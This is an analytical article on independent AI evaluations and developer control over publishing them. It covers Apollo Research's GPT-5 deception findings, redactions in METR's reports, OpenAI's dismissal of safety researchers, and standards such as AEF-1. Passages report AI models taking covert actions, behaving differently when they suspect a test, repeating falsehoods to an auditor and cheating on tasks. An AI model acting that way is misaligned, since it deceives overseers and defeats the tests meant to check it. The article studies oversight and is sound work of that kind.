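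The Impossible Coding Task environment had also affected the card's claim about test awareness. GPT-5 rarely recognized it as a test of alignment, and under the old definition the model misbehaved there more than half the time. When Apollo pooled all the environments, those runs contributed to the impression that the model misbehaved more when it did not suspect a test. Under the new definition, a very weak correlation remained in the pooled data (−0.051 on a scale from −1 to 1), which Apollo traced to differences between the environments. Apollo found no significant correlation within most environments, and in one the model took covert actions more often when it recognized the test.

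Apollo Research withdrew the claim that its data were clear evidence that GPT-5 behaves well because it suspects a test, though it still could not rule out that the model does so. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 still contains the original claim. OpenAI could add a note, since it does revise its cards and changed the one for Astra on three dates in September 2026. Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Mythos Preview so that the findings of Eleos AI, which studies the welfare of AI systems, matched that organization's latest report.

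OpenAI's system card made GPT-5 look more deceptive than Apollo's report did, and Apollo described the card's figures as its own, so the comparison does not show OpenAI softening Apollo's results. However, the card's account of the false readings left out o3's near-perfect honesty on that test. This omission hid that GPT-5, although better than its predecessor on average, was much worse in at least one situation. Apollo also reported that in 18% of runs with the strongly worded goal, GPT-5 repeated the falsehood to the auditor when caught.

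OpenAI also added its own evidence to the account of Apollo's work. To show that Apollo's scenarios were designed to provoke deception, it reported that its monitor had flagged about 2.1% of GPT-5's responses in a representative set of conversations, down from 4.8% for o3. The point is fair, but a hurried reader could mistake these figures for Apollo's.

### Whether developers report selectively

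The case for trusting system cards is that developers have published embarrassing findings in them, which a company that routinely removed such findings would not have done. Anthropic published advice not to deploy an early model, and OpenAI published an account of its new flagship model attacking open-source projects in simulation. OpenAI also included METR's observation in the GPT-5 card that, if METR had found serious risks, the best time to act on them would already have passed.

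But these examples are better evidence against wholesale suppression than against milder selection. A developer can publish a bad result but leave out a worse comparison, or place the bad result 60 pages after a favorable headline. The contents list in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 puts the sections on the UK institute and Apollo on pages 66 to 68, with about a page for each. In the executive summary of its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR's testing one sentence, describing the findings as "consistent with this assessment" of low risk from automated AI research. A summary has to be short, and METR's own text appears later in the card, but someone who reads only the summary learns only that METR agreed.

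Three kinds of evidence could show that a developer was selecting findings because they were unfavorable:

- An evaluator's own report contains a damaging result that it had given the developer before release, and the card omits it.
- An evaluator publicly objects to the developer's summary.
- Across many cards, developers give numbers for the tests that went well and only describe the ones that went badly.

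The record contains only hints of the first and third. The missing o3 comparison resembles the first, though Apollo may not have asked OpenAI to include it. The third could explain why the US center's biology test and five of Apollo's six Astra environments have no published results, but so could unremarkable or classified results. None of the cases here includes an evaluator's complaint that a developer distorted its findings. This is only mildly reassuring, because confidentiality agreements may prevent evaluators from complaining.

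Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announced a study comparing the transparency and verifiability of Anthropic's reporting with that of four of its earlier cards and others from OpenAI and Google. Such a comparison can show that a developer has stopped reporting a test, but it cannot reveal a finding that never appeared in any card.

Apollo's list of its work is a better starting point because it comes from the evaluator. It covers 16 contributions to system cards between August 2024 and July 2026 (12 for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta), with a line on what Apollo considered the key finding in each. Readers can compare those lines with the cards. No Anthropic model appears after Opus 4.6, although Anthropic had said it remained interested in working with Apollo, and the list gives no reason for this. The list would be a much stronger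 check if it included every test Apollo had completed, with the number of runs and a note wherever the developer had left out the result.

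## Arguments for and against company review

When a finding appears only in a system card, the developer controls what the public reads about it. An evaluator that publishes its own report avoids this, but the developer may still have rights over that report. Hardly anyone argues that developers should have no such rights. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter allows redaction on a short list of grounds, and Cotra accepts some redaction to protect intellectual property. The dispute is mostly over how much further a developer's rights should go.

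The case for review has three premises:

1. Evaluators see trade secrets and details that would help attackers.
2. Evaluators can misread a company's internal data, and its staff can correct them.
3. Companies that could not review reports would give evaluators less access.

If all three are true, the public may learn more from reviewed reports than from unreviewed ones, because developers would show much less to evaluators who were free to publish anything.

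### Trade secrets and details useful to attackers

Evaluators see companies' secrets. Four competing companies gave METR access to internal models for a single report. When Anthropic announced METR's new access, it wrote that it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. An evaluator that closed this gap would know much of what a competitor would want to know.

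Attackers also target evaluators. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR key for running public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

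These incidents are a better argument for limiting what evaluators store than for letting companies edit reports. A thief who broke into METR could steal an unredacted draft. Publication review only prevents an evaluator from publishing sensitive information, by mistake or on purpose.

Evaluators can easily reveal trade secrets by mistake. An evaluator that works on hacking can usually recognize instructions that would help a hacker, and will want to cut them without being asked. But it may not realize that a harmless-looking number reveals something about a company's methods. Suppose a report mentions that a training run took 40 days, and a competitor already knows roughly how many chips the company used. The competitor can estimate the computation used to train the model, compare it with the model's scores, and judge how efficient the company's training is. The company's own staff are most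 likely to notice this before publication.

This is a good argument for letting the company remove the number, but not for letting it block the report. It also doesn't settle who should decide whether the number is a secret. The company knows best what a competitor could do with it, but also has the most to gain from exaggerating the harm.

### Errors about internal data

Anthropic's comments on METR's October 2026 review are a small example of useful correction. Jurkovic and colleagues mostly made minor wording changes in response, but they also improved their methodology. Outsiders who work from internal records can easily miss that a team changed the definition of a measure halfway through the year, or that a log has a gap because a server was down. An engineer at the company may be able to explain this in a minute. If the evaluator publishes the mistake instead, the company can use it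 to cast doubt on the whole report.

Companies also misread their own data. Anthropic miscounted the answers to its staff survey, and METR found the error. A company's review doesn't catch every mistake in an evaluator's work. OpenAI published Apollo Research's figures for GPT-5 even though they relied on a loose definition of deception that made OpenAI's model look worse. Apollo later adopted a stricter definition.

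A bigger problem is that a company has more reason to look for errors that make it look bad than for errors that make it look good. Suppose a draft contains five errors of each kind, and the company's staff catch four of the unflattering ones and one of the flattering ones. The published report has five errors, and four of them favor the company. Every correction was right and the report is more accurate, but it is now biased. An evaluator can reduce this bias by checking favorable claims as hard as the company checks unfavorable ones.

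A company can correct errors without power over the text if it can see the draft and comment on it, as the companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report did during their week of notice.

### Whether companies would otherwise give less access

The case for review depends most on the claim that companies would give evaluators less access without it. OpenAI started requiring approval of METR's reports when it began sharing more sensitive information, and both OpenAI and Anthropic privately sought significant control over publication in 2026.

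An exchange with the British Parliament is further evidence. After METR published its November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, a House of Commons committee asked the company for the unredacted version. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused in a December 4 letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), on the grounds that the material was too sensitive to provide. Anthropic had shown this material to METR, whose report it could redact, but would not give it to legislators, over whose publications it had no such right.

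On the other hand, Anthropic gave METR more access in October 2026 while giving up its veto. If access depended on a veto, we would expect Anthropic to have kept the veto or offered less access. Anthropic made both changes after its chief executive publicly promised them, which suggests that what a company will accept depends partly on what outsiders expect of it. Anthropic did keep a right to redact, and in the agreements made public so far, developers that gave evaluators inside access kept some power to remove secrets. The evidence that access depends on a right to redact is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it depends on a veto.

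Nobody has tested the claim directly. A test would require a developer to offer the same access on two sets of terms. A company's prediction of what it would refuse is weak evidence, because it is also a bargaining position.

Even if the claim is true, the public may not be better off with every kind of review. Suppose an evaluator with access only to the public version of a model learns 20 facts about its risks and publishes them all. With inside access, it would learn 100, and the company would let it publish 30. Readers would get ten more facts and a judgment that takes the 70 unpublished ones into account. METR's November assessment seems to fit this pattern. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence, but the public would not have had the scores of unreleased models without METR's access.

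But it also matters which facts are published. If the company chose the 30 that made it look safest, readers might get a less accurate picture than from the 20 that nobody had selected. The example also compares inside access under review only with no inside access, and omits a third option, inside access with narrower review. If the company could remove facts only on a short list of grounds, the evaluator could publish 60 of the 100, and the company still agreed to take part, readers would be better off.

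### When evidence of risk is also proprietary

The first argument against review is that, to judge a risk, readers often need information that companies consider proprietary. In Anthropic's letter to Parliament, White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR’s work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. She also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. METR and Anthropic therefore both accept a finding that White called serious, but nobody else can properly check it.

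Cotra argues that open evidence matters more than verification at this stage. Evaluators can only verify precise claims, and she thinks companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, who form hypotheses, look for evidence in many ways and publish what they find.

Redaction harms exploratory research more than it harms verification. If a company claims to monitor 99% of its AI agents' activity, an evaluator can inspect confidential logs and report whether the figure is right. Readers lose some detail but still learn whether the claim is true. In exploratory research, nobody has settled which questions to ask or how to measure the answers, so other researchers need to see the evidence itself.

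Cotra also expects open evidence to help companies learn from one another. Sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult, so companies learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish. Cotra often talks to researchers at AI companies who study other companies' system cards and risk reports for practical lessons, but these documents usually lack the necessary detail. Scientists outside the companies would also benefit. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less from faster progress, so they might support stricter safety standards than the industry would choose.

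Anthropic's reason for its redactions was that competitors could use the information, but Cotra wants competitors to use it, at least when it concerns safety. Describing how a company monitors its agents mostly helps other companies become safer, while describing how it speeds up research mostly helps them speed up theirs. Some details do both. For example, a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it safer and also easier to sell. A company that decides alone whether to publish such a method has a commercial reason to keep it secret, even if the public would gain from its release.

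One argument for company review is that it need not hide most of an investigation's evidence. Cotra thinks that anyone who carefully reads METR's report on the Hugging Face attack can interpret the findings about as well as she can, despite the material METR withheld. But that investigation concerned what OpenAI's agents had done during an attack, whereas METR's November assessment concerned how Anthropic does research, which is much harder to describe without helping competitors. In an assessment of that kind, the same right to redact can therefore remove most of the evidence.

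More access does not solve this problem by itself, because readers see only the evidence that the evaluator can publish. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to get useful results from the access that companies have promised.

### Evaluators that companies choose

A developer can also influence outside reports by choosing who writes them. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model for testing by a British government institute. A month later, Anthropic gave METR much wider access. It may have had good reasons for both decisions, but a developer that chooses its evaluators can favor those it finds easiest to work with and stop inviting the others.

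Gyges thinks METR cannot be a real check on Anthropic, partly because of METR's size and finances. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges estimates that the free use of models METR accepts from AI companies would be worth many millions of dollars if METR could sell it.

Gyges also traced METR's donations. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. It funded both the organization that METR grew out of and a program at the RAND Corporation that later gave METR $10 million. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving intended the RAND money for METR but admits being unable to prove it.

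Anthropic's power to end METR's access seems a stronger objection than the one about donations, though Gyges treats it as the least important. The financial links are indirect, and METR could probably replace a donor more easily than it could replace Anthropic's cooperation. If Anthropic disliked a report, it could end METR's access without involving any donor.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some White House officials and AI executives share this distrust and consider the existing evaluators too closely tied to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the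 research community has always been small and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models, which explains the ties but doesn't make them harmless.

According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots, and METR never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. This answers criticism of the early work better than criticism of the 2026 arrangements, which Amodei compared to bank supervision.

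METR's record is a better answer to Gyges. Five months after METR's critical review of May 2026, Anthropic gave METR more access. A company that punished criticism would have looked for another evaluator. But this is only one case, and METR had agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

Redactions do more harm when readers doubt an evaluator's independence. Readers who share Gyges' suspicions need to check the evidence for themselves. By redacting the November assessment, Anthropic also took away METR's best way to show skeptics that it had judged the company fairly.

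### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

A company can influence what its employees tell an evaluator before it reviews the evaluator's report. The risks of talking to evaluators became a public issue in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety staff members, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

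OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company also described a pattern of misconduct. A week later, it denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI has not made its specific reasons public. In Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), the company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

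The researchers disputed this, and each gave a different account of the reason:

- Korbak, METR's contact in the Hugging Face investigation, said OpenAI had told him, but never in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.
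- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes, according to the letter by Korbak and colleagues.

The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies. According to the letter, the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, and the company was still developing its policies while the work was under way. OpenAI told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group, which may mean that some of it did involve that work. METR declined to comment, and outsiders cannot tell whether Korbak shared anything he should have withheld.

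Both supporters and opponents of company review can cite this case. A company that can remove secrets from the final report has less reason to restrict what its engineers say during the investigation. But a company with this right can still frighten its employees into silence, and a list of redactions won't include evidence that an engineer chose not to mention.

OpenAI told staff in an internal memo that it did not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. One was to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations, which would protect secrets and reduce the fear of breaking an unwritten rule. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives also asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers.

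### Rights that companies rarely use

Anthropic held a veto over three METR reviews in 2026 and blocked none of them. Supporters of company review can cite this as evidence that companies use vetoes responsibly. Critics can reply that there would also be no vetoes if a cautious evaluator left troublesome claims out of its drafts. METR has acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims.

METR's blunt review in May suggests that the company's veto did not worry it much. Even if the company gave up the veto, an evaluator would still fear losing its access. To that extent, the critics' argument is against letting companies choose their evaluators.

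A company's veto over publication still matters when the evaluator is willing to lose its access. Without a veto, an evaluator that finds something alarming can publish it and accept that the company may never invite it back. A veto removes that option in a situation where readers may most need to rely on the evaluator.

A company that would use its veto over an outside evaluator's report only to protect secrets would lose very little by exchanging it for a right to remove secrets from the report. If the company keeps the veto, readers have to wonder what else it might use the veto for.

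### Review rights in drug trials

Drug companies have long paid outside doctors and universities to test their products, and researchers have counted how often these companies hold rights over publication. Three studies are especially useful for comparison: Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006), *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials*; Kasenda and colleagues (2016), *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*; and Mello, Clarridge and Studdert (2005), *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry*.

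| Study | Design and sample | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | Compared the protocols (detailed plans) of 44 industry-initiated trials with the published articles. Danish ethics committees had approved the trials in 1994 and 1995 | 40 protocols (91%) restricted publication rights. In 22 (50%), the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. No article mentioned the restrictions |
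| Kasenda and colleagues | Examined 647 protocols of randomized trials with industry involvement, which six ethics committees had approved from 2000 to 2003, and the resulting articles | 456 protocols mentioned a publication agreement. In 393 of these (86%), the company could at least review manuscripts and in some cases reject them |
| Mello and colleagues | Surveyed administrators who negotiated trial contracts at US medical schools. 107 of 122 schools took part | More than 85% would not let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. Half would let it draft the manuscript, and 24% would let it insert its own statistical analyses |

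The studies measured how often companies held these rights, not how often they used them to change a conclusion. In one well-known case, a company used such a right to hold back a study. Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, found that cheaper thyroid drugs worked as well as her sponsor's. Her contract required the sponsor's written consent to publish, a term similar to one in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts. In 1995, under threat of legal action, she withdrew her article from the medical journal *JAMA* shortly before it was due to appear. The journal published it in 1997.

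The most useful finding for readers of AI evaluations is that most medical articles did not disclose the trial's publication agreement. Kasenda and colleagues could read the publication terms for 268 published trials, and the articles for 197 of them (74%) did not mention the agreement. In 25 cases the authors' statements suggested that they had been free to publish, but 18 of the protocols contained restrictions, so a general claim of independence did not reliably show what the contract allowed. METR's notes on who could approve or redact its reports are much better disclosure than most of these medical articles offered.

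Researchers could not easily repeat this study for AI. Ethics committees had kept the drug trial protocols, so Kasenda and colleagues could compare the promises in them with what was published. No similar archive of AI evaluation agreements is open to researchers, and some of those agreements make their own terms confidential.

The comparison with drug research is closest where one company controls what outsiders can test. The maker of an unapproved drug decides who receives it, as an AI developer does with an unreleased model, and both have a commercial interest in the result. Competition can also lead research institutions to accept worse contract terms. In the survey by Mello and colleagues, 69% of administrators felt that competition for research money put pressure on them to compromise. AI evaluators compete more for access than for money, but they face a similar temptation.

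The comparison is weaker in other respects:

- A reader can usually interpret a drug trial without knowing how the company makes the drug. To judge whether an AI model is hiding its abilities, an evaluator may need to know how the company trained it, so companies have a better reason to check AI reports for secrets.
- Drug trials now usually register their main measure of success in advance, which helps outsiders notice if the published article leaves it out. AI evaluators often change their tests as they learn how a model behaves.
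- Drug regulators can examine a company's data before they approve a product. A redacted AI report may be the fullest account that anyone outside the company and its evaluator ever sees.
- Drug sponsors usually pay for the trial, while METR takes no payment for its evaluations.

The medical evidence therefore supports a duty to disclose review rights more clearly than it supports abolishing them. Most of the medical schools that rejected the strongest rights continued to work with industry, so institutions can refuse those rights without ending the research. But medical schools had more bargaining power than AI evaluators do, because a drug company needs hospitals and patients for its trials, while an AI developer can often release a model without any outside evaluation.

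### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors may seem to support secrecy. In the United States, bank examiners' reports are normally confidential, and a bank generally may not publish its own examination rating. Confidentiality encourages banks to speak openly with examiners and reduces the risk that a critical report will cause a bank run. METR can already publish far more than a bank examiner can.

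But bank examiners, unlike METR, can rely on the government's powers instead of publicity. A bank cannot end an examination because it dislikes the findings, or choose a friendlier examiner the next year. An AI company that demanded the same confidentiality would be asking for a benefit of bank supervision without being subject to a regulator's powers.

Confidential supervision can fail even with those powers. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at comparable banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Customers could not read the findings. Publishing them earlier might have warned customers or started the run on the bank sooner. Publishing a critical AI evaluation carries less of this risk, because the report cannot make the model more dangerous unless it gives attackers useful details, whereas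 a run can destroy a bank.

The British committee has asked for something closer to the banking arrangement. When Anthropic refused to supply the unredacted METR report, the committee's chair replied the same day in a letter, Byrne (2026), *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He also wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

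Byrne asked for the report by December 11, 2026. Disclosing it confidentially would let people whom neither Anthropic nor METR had chosen compare METR's conclusions with the missing evidence. It would also test how much of Anthropic's objection concerns competitors, since the committee has offered to keep the report from them. But ordinary readers still could not check the conclusions, and a parliamentary committee lacks a bank regulator's staff and its power to give the company orders.

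## Standards and laws on who controls publication

Developers' power over outside reports comes mostly from contracts. Since late 2025, evaluators and developers have published rules on what these contracts should contain, and legislators have begun to regulate outside testing. The evaluators' rules address publication most directly. The American laws mostly concern what a developer must publish about itself, while the European Union's code of practice limits how long a developer may delay some outside findings.

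### AEF-1 and its gaps

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published a standard called AEF-1 on December 4, 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The standard includes a checklist for evaluators to record the conditions they worked under. METR completed one for its Frontier Risk Report, and the forum lists Transluce and SecureBio among the other early adopters.

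Section 2.2 of the standard requires that the system provider "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Section 2.4 requires that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation." An evaluator with a conflict of interest can therefore meet the standard by disclosing the conflict, unless the developer controls the evaluator.

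The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argued that these clauses leave large gaps. As Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, pointed out, the question about employment covers only staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". It misses people who recently left a company or may soon join it:

- During METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job. METR's answer on simultaneous employment was "No".
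- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI among other companies. METR's checklist for the report does not show this.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and contributed to its GPT-4o system card. He later coauthored a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman's evidence for the job talks is a disclosure in METR's report, so METR told readers more than the employment question required. But another evaluator could have truthfully answered "No" and disclosed nothing more. Adding a checklist question about recent work and pending job offers would close most of this gap.

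AEF-1 is also lenient about competitors. Section 2.2 does not stop one developer from controlling an organization that evaluates another, though section 2.4(3) requires disclosure of a competitor's equity stake. This could matter for Goodfire, which is now assessing OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the work. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for writing medical guidelines. A panelist with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

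Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of future access. This is true, but it is hard to fault the standard for it, because a form can only disclose that hope. Removing the pressure it creates would require someone other than the developer to decide who gets access.

### AEF-1 applied to Transluce's agreement with OpenAI

Transluce has promised to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its six-week pilot at OpenAI. The table compares four of the standard's clauses with the terms that Transluce announced in November 2026.

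| AEF-1 clause | Relevant facts about the pilot | What the clause makes visible | What it leaves to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, control by the developer | Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace | Whether OpenAI controls Transluce's organization or finances | Which Transluce staff may take part, and whether they get more access |
| 2.4, conflicts of interest | OpenAI can screen the staff for conflicts | Conflicts that Transluce discloses | Which conflicts disqualify somebody from the pilot |
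| 2.4(3), a competitor's equity | Transluce is a nonprofit, so it has no shares for a competitor to buy | Very little in this case | Nothing |
| 2.4(5), simultaneous employment | The staff work at OpenAI's offices but for Transluce | Whether any of them also works for OpenAI or a competitor | Whether to offer one of them a job during or after the pilot |

Transluce can probably meet section 2.2 easily, because OpenAI neither owns nor pays it. But OpenAI can still influence the assessment by deciding which Transluce staff can work on it. If OpenAI cited security to reject the researcher who knew most about detecting hidden reasoning, the assessment would be weaker, but Transluce's statement under section 2.2 would still be true.

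Transluce discloses its staff's conflicts of interest to readers, and OpenAI screens the same people for conflicts before letting them in. OpenAI has a fair reason to keep out someone who is about to join a competitor, but less reason to reject a known critic of the company. If OpenAI rejected someone, readers would not know the reason unless Transluce told them.

These four clauses do not cover the two restrictions that most affect the public report, those on non-public information and on internal-only models. If Transluce filled in the full AEF-1 checklist, readers could compare these conditions with those of other evaluations, but OpenAI would have the same power over the text.

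The standard can still put some pressure on developers. If ten evaluators publish their conditions in the same format, and nine were allowed to report on internal models, the tenth can show the developer's lawyers that competing developers accepted terms more favorable to evaluators. This will work only if many evaluators complete the checklist, including those with the worst terms, who may have signed agreements to keep those terms secret.

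### Full editorial control or a right to describe redactions

In its open letter of September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum set a higher standard for evaluators who work inside a company, saying they should have "full editorial control" and publish their findings and evidence "subject only to a time-limited redaction process". The Forum limits redaction to "critical interests" in five listed areas, including intellectual property and security. It also calls for narrower non-disclosure agreements, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unfavorable report. More than 200 people have signed the letter, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

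METR accepts wider grounds for redaction but insists on telling readers about the effect. On October 14, the day before Anthropic announced METR's new access, METR published its approach to risk assessment. METR explained in its November assessment of Anthropic that this approach allowed it to tell readers whether the company had removed anything and whether any of METR's findings "depended significantly on redacted information". The same terms applied to METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report, and in both cases Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

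In a hypothetical case, an evaluator learns that a developer's safety team missed its own deadline for testing a monitor by two months. The fact is non-public and embarrassing, but it would not help an attacker or a competitor. The developer would have no ground for removing it under the letter's conditions, but could remove it under METR's terms with Anthropic. METR could then say that one of its findings had depended on the missing fact.

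The letter therefore protects more of the evidence from being cut, while METR's approach helps keep readers from assuming that they have seen all of it. The letter calls for openness about "the broader terms of the evaluation", but it does not expressly give evaluators the right to describe what a developer cut. Under its terms, a developer could remove a key passage on a legitimate ground, such as public safety, and the evaluator would have no clear permission to explain how much its conclusion relied on that passage. An agreement could easily include both protections.

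The letter might also have changed METR's November assessment less than its wording suggests. Anthropic said its redactions protected information that could speed up other developers, and it could have described that information as intellectual property. METR's best objection would have been that Anthropic's interest in protecting it was not "critical", but the letter does not say who would decide that.

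In its principles of September 30, Apollo Research proposed "claim-based, publicly reported assessments", in which evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. On a separate page of norms, Apollo rules out work that would lead to "a misrepresentation of our research or research results". Apollo also excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

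Any evaluator can apply Apollo's rule against misrepresentation as a minimum in any contract. The rule clearly forbids letting a developer change "we found deception" to "we found no deception", but it is harder to apply to a report that is accurate and missing half its evidence. If Apollo may explain the gap, as it may in its OpenAI pilot, readers know that the account is incomplete. Otherwise, Apollo would have to decide whether the omission was serious enough to count as misrepresentation.

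Apollo also withholds some of its own research. According to the norms, Apollo's work could pose risks if certain people obtained it, so Apollo shares sensitive information with as few people as practical. When a report on scheming lacks details, Apollo may have withheld them, rather than the developer.

Transluce refers readers to its Independence and Transparency Policy for how it generally protects its independence, and it published the limits on this report with the pilot's terms. It claims editorial control there, but the letter's standard of *full* editorial control is stricter and allows redaction only for a short list of reasons and for a limited time.

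The difference is awkward for Transluce, because it chairs the forum that published the letter. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity, as all the signatories did. Eight weeks later, Transluce accepted terms that fall short of it in several ways:

| The letter's condition | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|
| Redaction only to protect critical interests on a closed list | OpenAI can request redaction of any non-public information |
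| A time limit on redaction | None announced |
| Public release of findings and evidence | No public results on internal-only models |
| Access like that of highly privileged employees | Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's |
| Prompt, unfiltered communication with the board | Transluce can take concerns directly to a board committee, after trying OpenAI's staff first |
| No pay that depends on the findings | Met, since Transluce takes no payment |
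| Openness about the terms | Met before the pilot began |

The letter describes its conditions as the minimum for credible embedded evaluations. By that standard, the pilot is not yet credible. Transluce can reply that it called the pilot a first step and published the pilot's shortcomings itself, and that refusing would have left the public with no report. But an organization that sets a minimum and then accepts less gives developers a reason to treat the minimum as negotiable.

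### OpenAI's rules for its assessors

OpenAI's published rules have become less restrictive over time. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that "we review and approve publications from third-party assessments", which gave it the final decision on publication. In its September 2026 principles, quoted by Constantin, OpenAI wrote that access should let assessors "reach their own conclusions about the effectiveness of our safeguards". The principles also allow delays and redaction requests, however, so an assessor may still be unable to publish the evidence for its conclusions.

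The principles cover more than finished models. OpenAI wants assessors to examine safety cases for training and internal use, and to check whether staff followed the conditions they set. It also wants authorized testing of how AI agents behave around access controls and detection systems in realistic settings. Findings about internal practice are the hardest to publish without revealing confidential information, so the right to request redactions will probably matter more as assessors do more of this work.

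In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI recommended that evaluation standards require reports to give details of the claim under test, the tasks, the system, the budget, the methods used to draw out the model's ability, and the checks on whether the result is valid, all "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". The list does not include whether the developer reviewed the text, what it removed or how long it delayed publication. An evaluator could therefore follow every recommendation in the playbook without telling readers that OpenAI had approved the report.

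Even so, evaluators could use the playbook to argue against redactions. In it, OpenAI praises METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which estimated the model's time horizon at roughly 13 hours counting successes that came from cheating and about 6 hours excluding them. OpenAI wants reports to state which successes the evaluator excluded and how much the result depends on that choice. If OpenAI later asked an evaluator to remove such figures, the evaluator could quote this advice.

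OpenAI's protocols for the November 2026 pilots included conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". A waiting period between evaluating a company and working for it would address one of the gaps Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1, so OpenAI's rules may be stricter on this point than the evaluators' own standard.

Developers as a group have promised less. The Frontier Model Forum's joint report on outside assessments describes its member companies' approaches to using them "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when they are appropriate.

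Governments have also started to give advice. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, proposes reporting principles for developers, outside evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers. It acknowledges that these groups disclose information differently because their positions and interests differ.

### The European Union's code of practice

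The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but lets the companies do the evaluations themselves. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025, and companies that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified, independent outsiders test these models before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

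The promise has two exceptions. A company does not need outside evaluators if the new model is at least as safe, under the code's criteria, as one it has already assessed. It also does not need them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception depends on what "qualified" means. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop its AI Office held on the subject.

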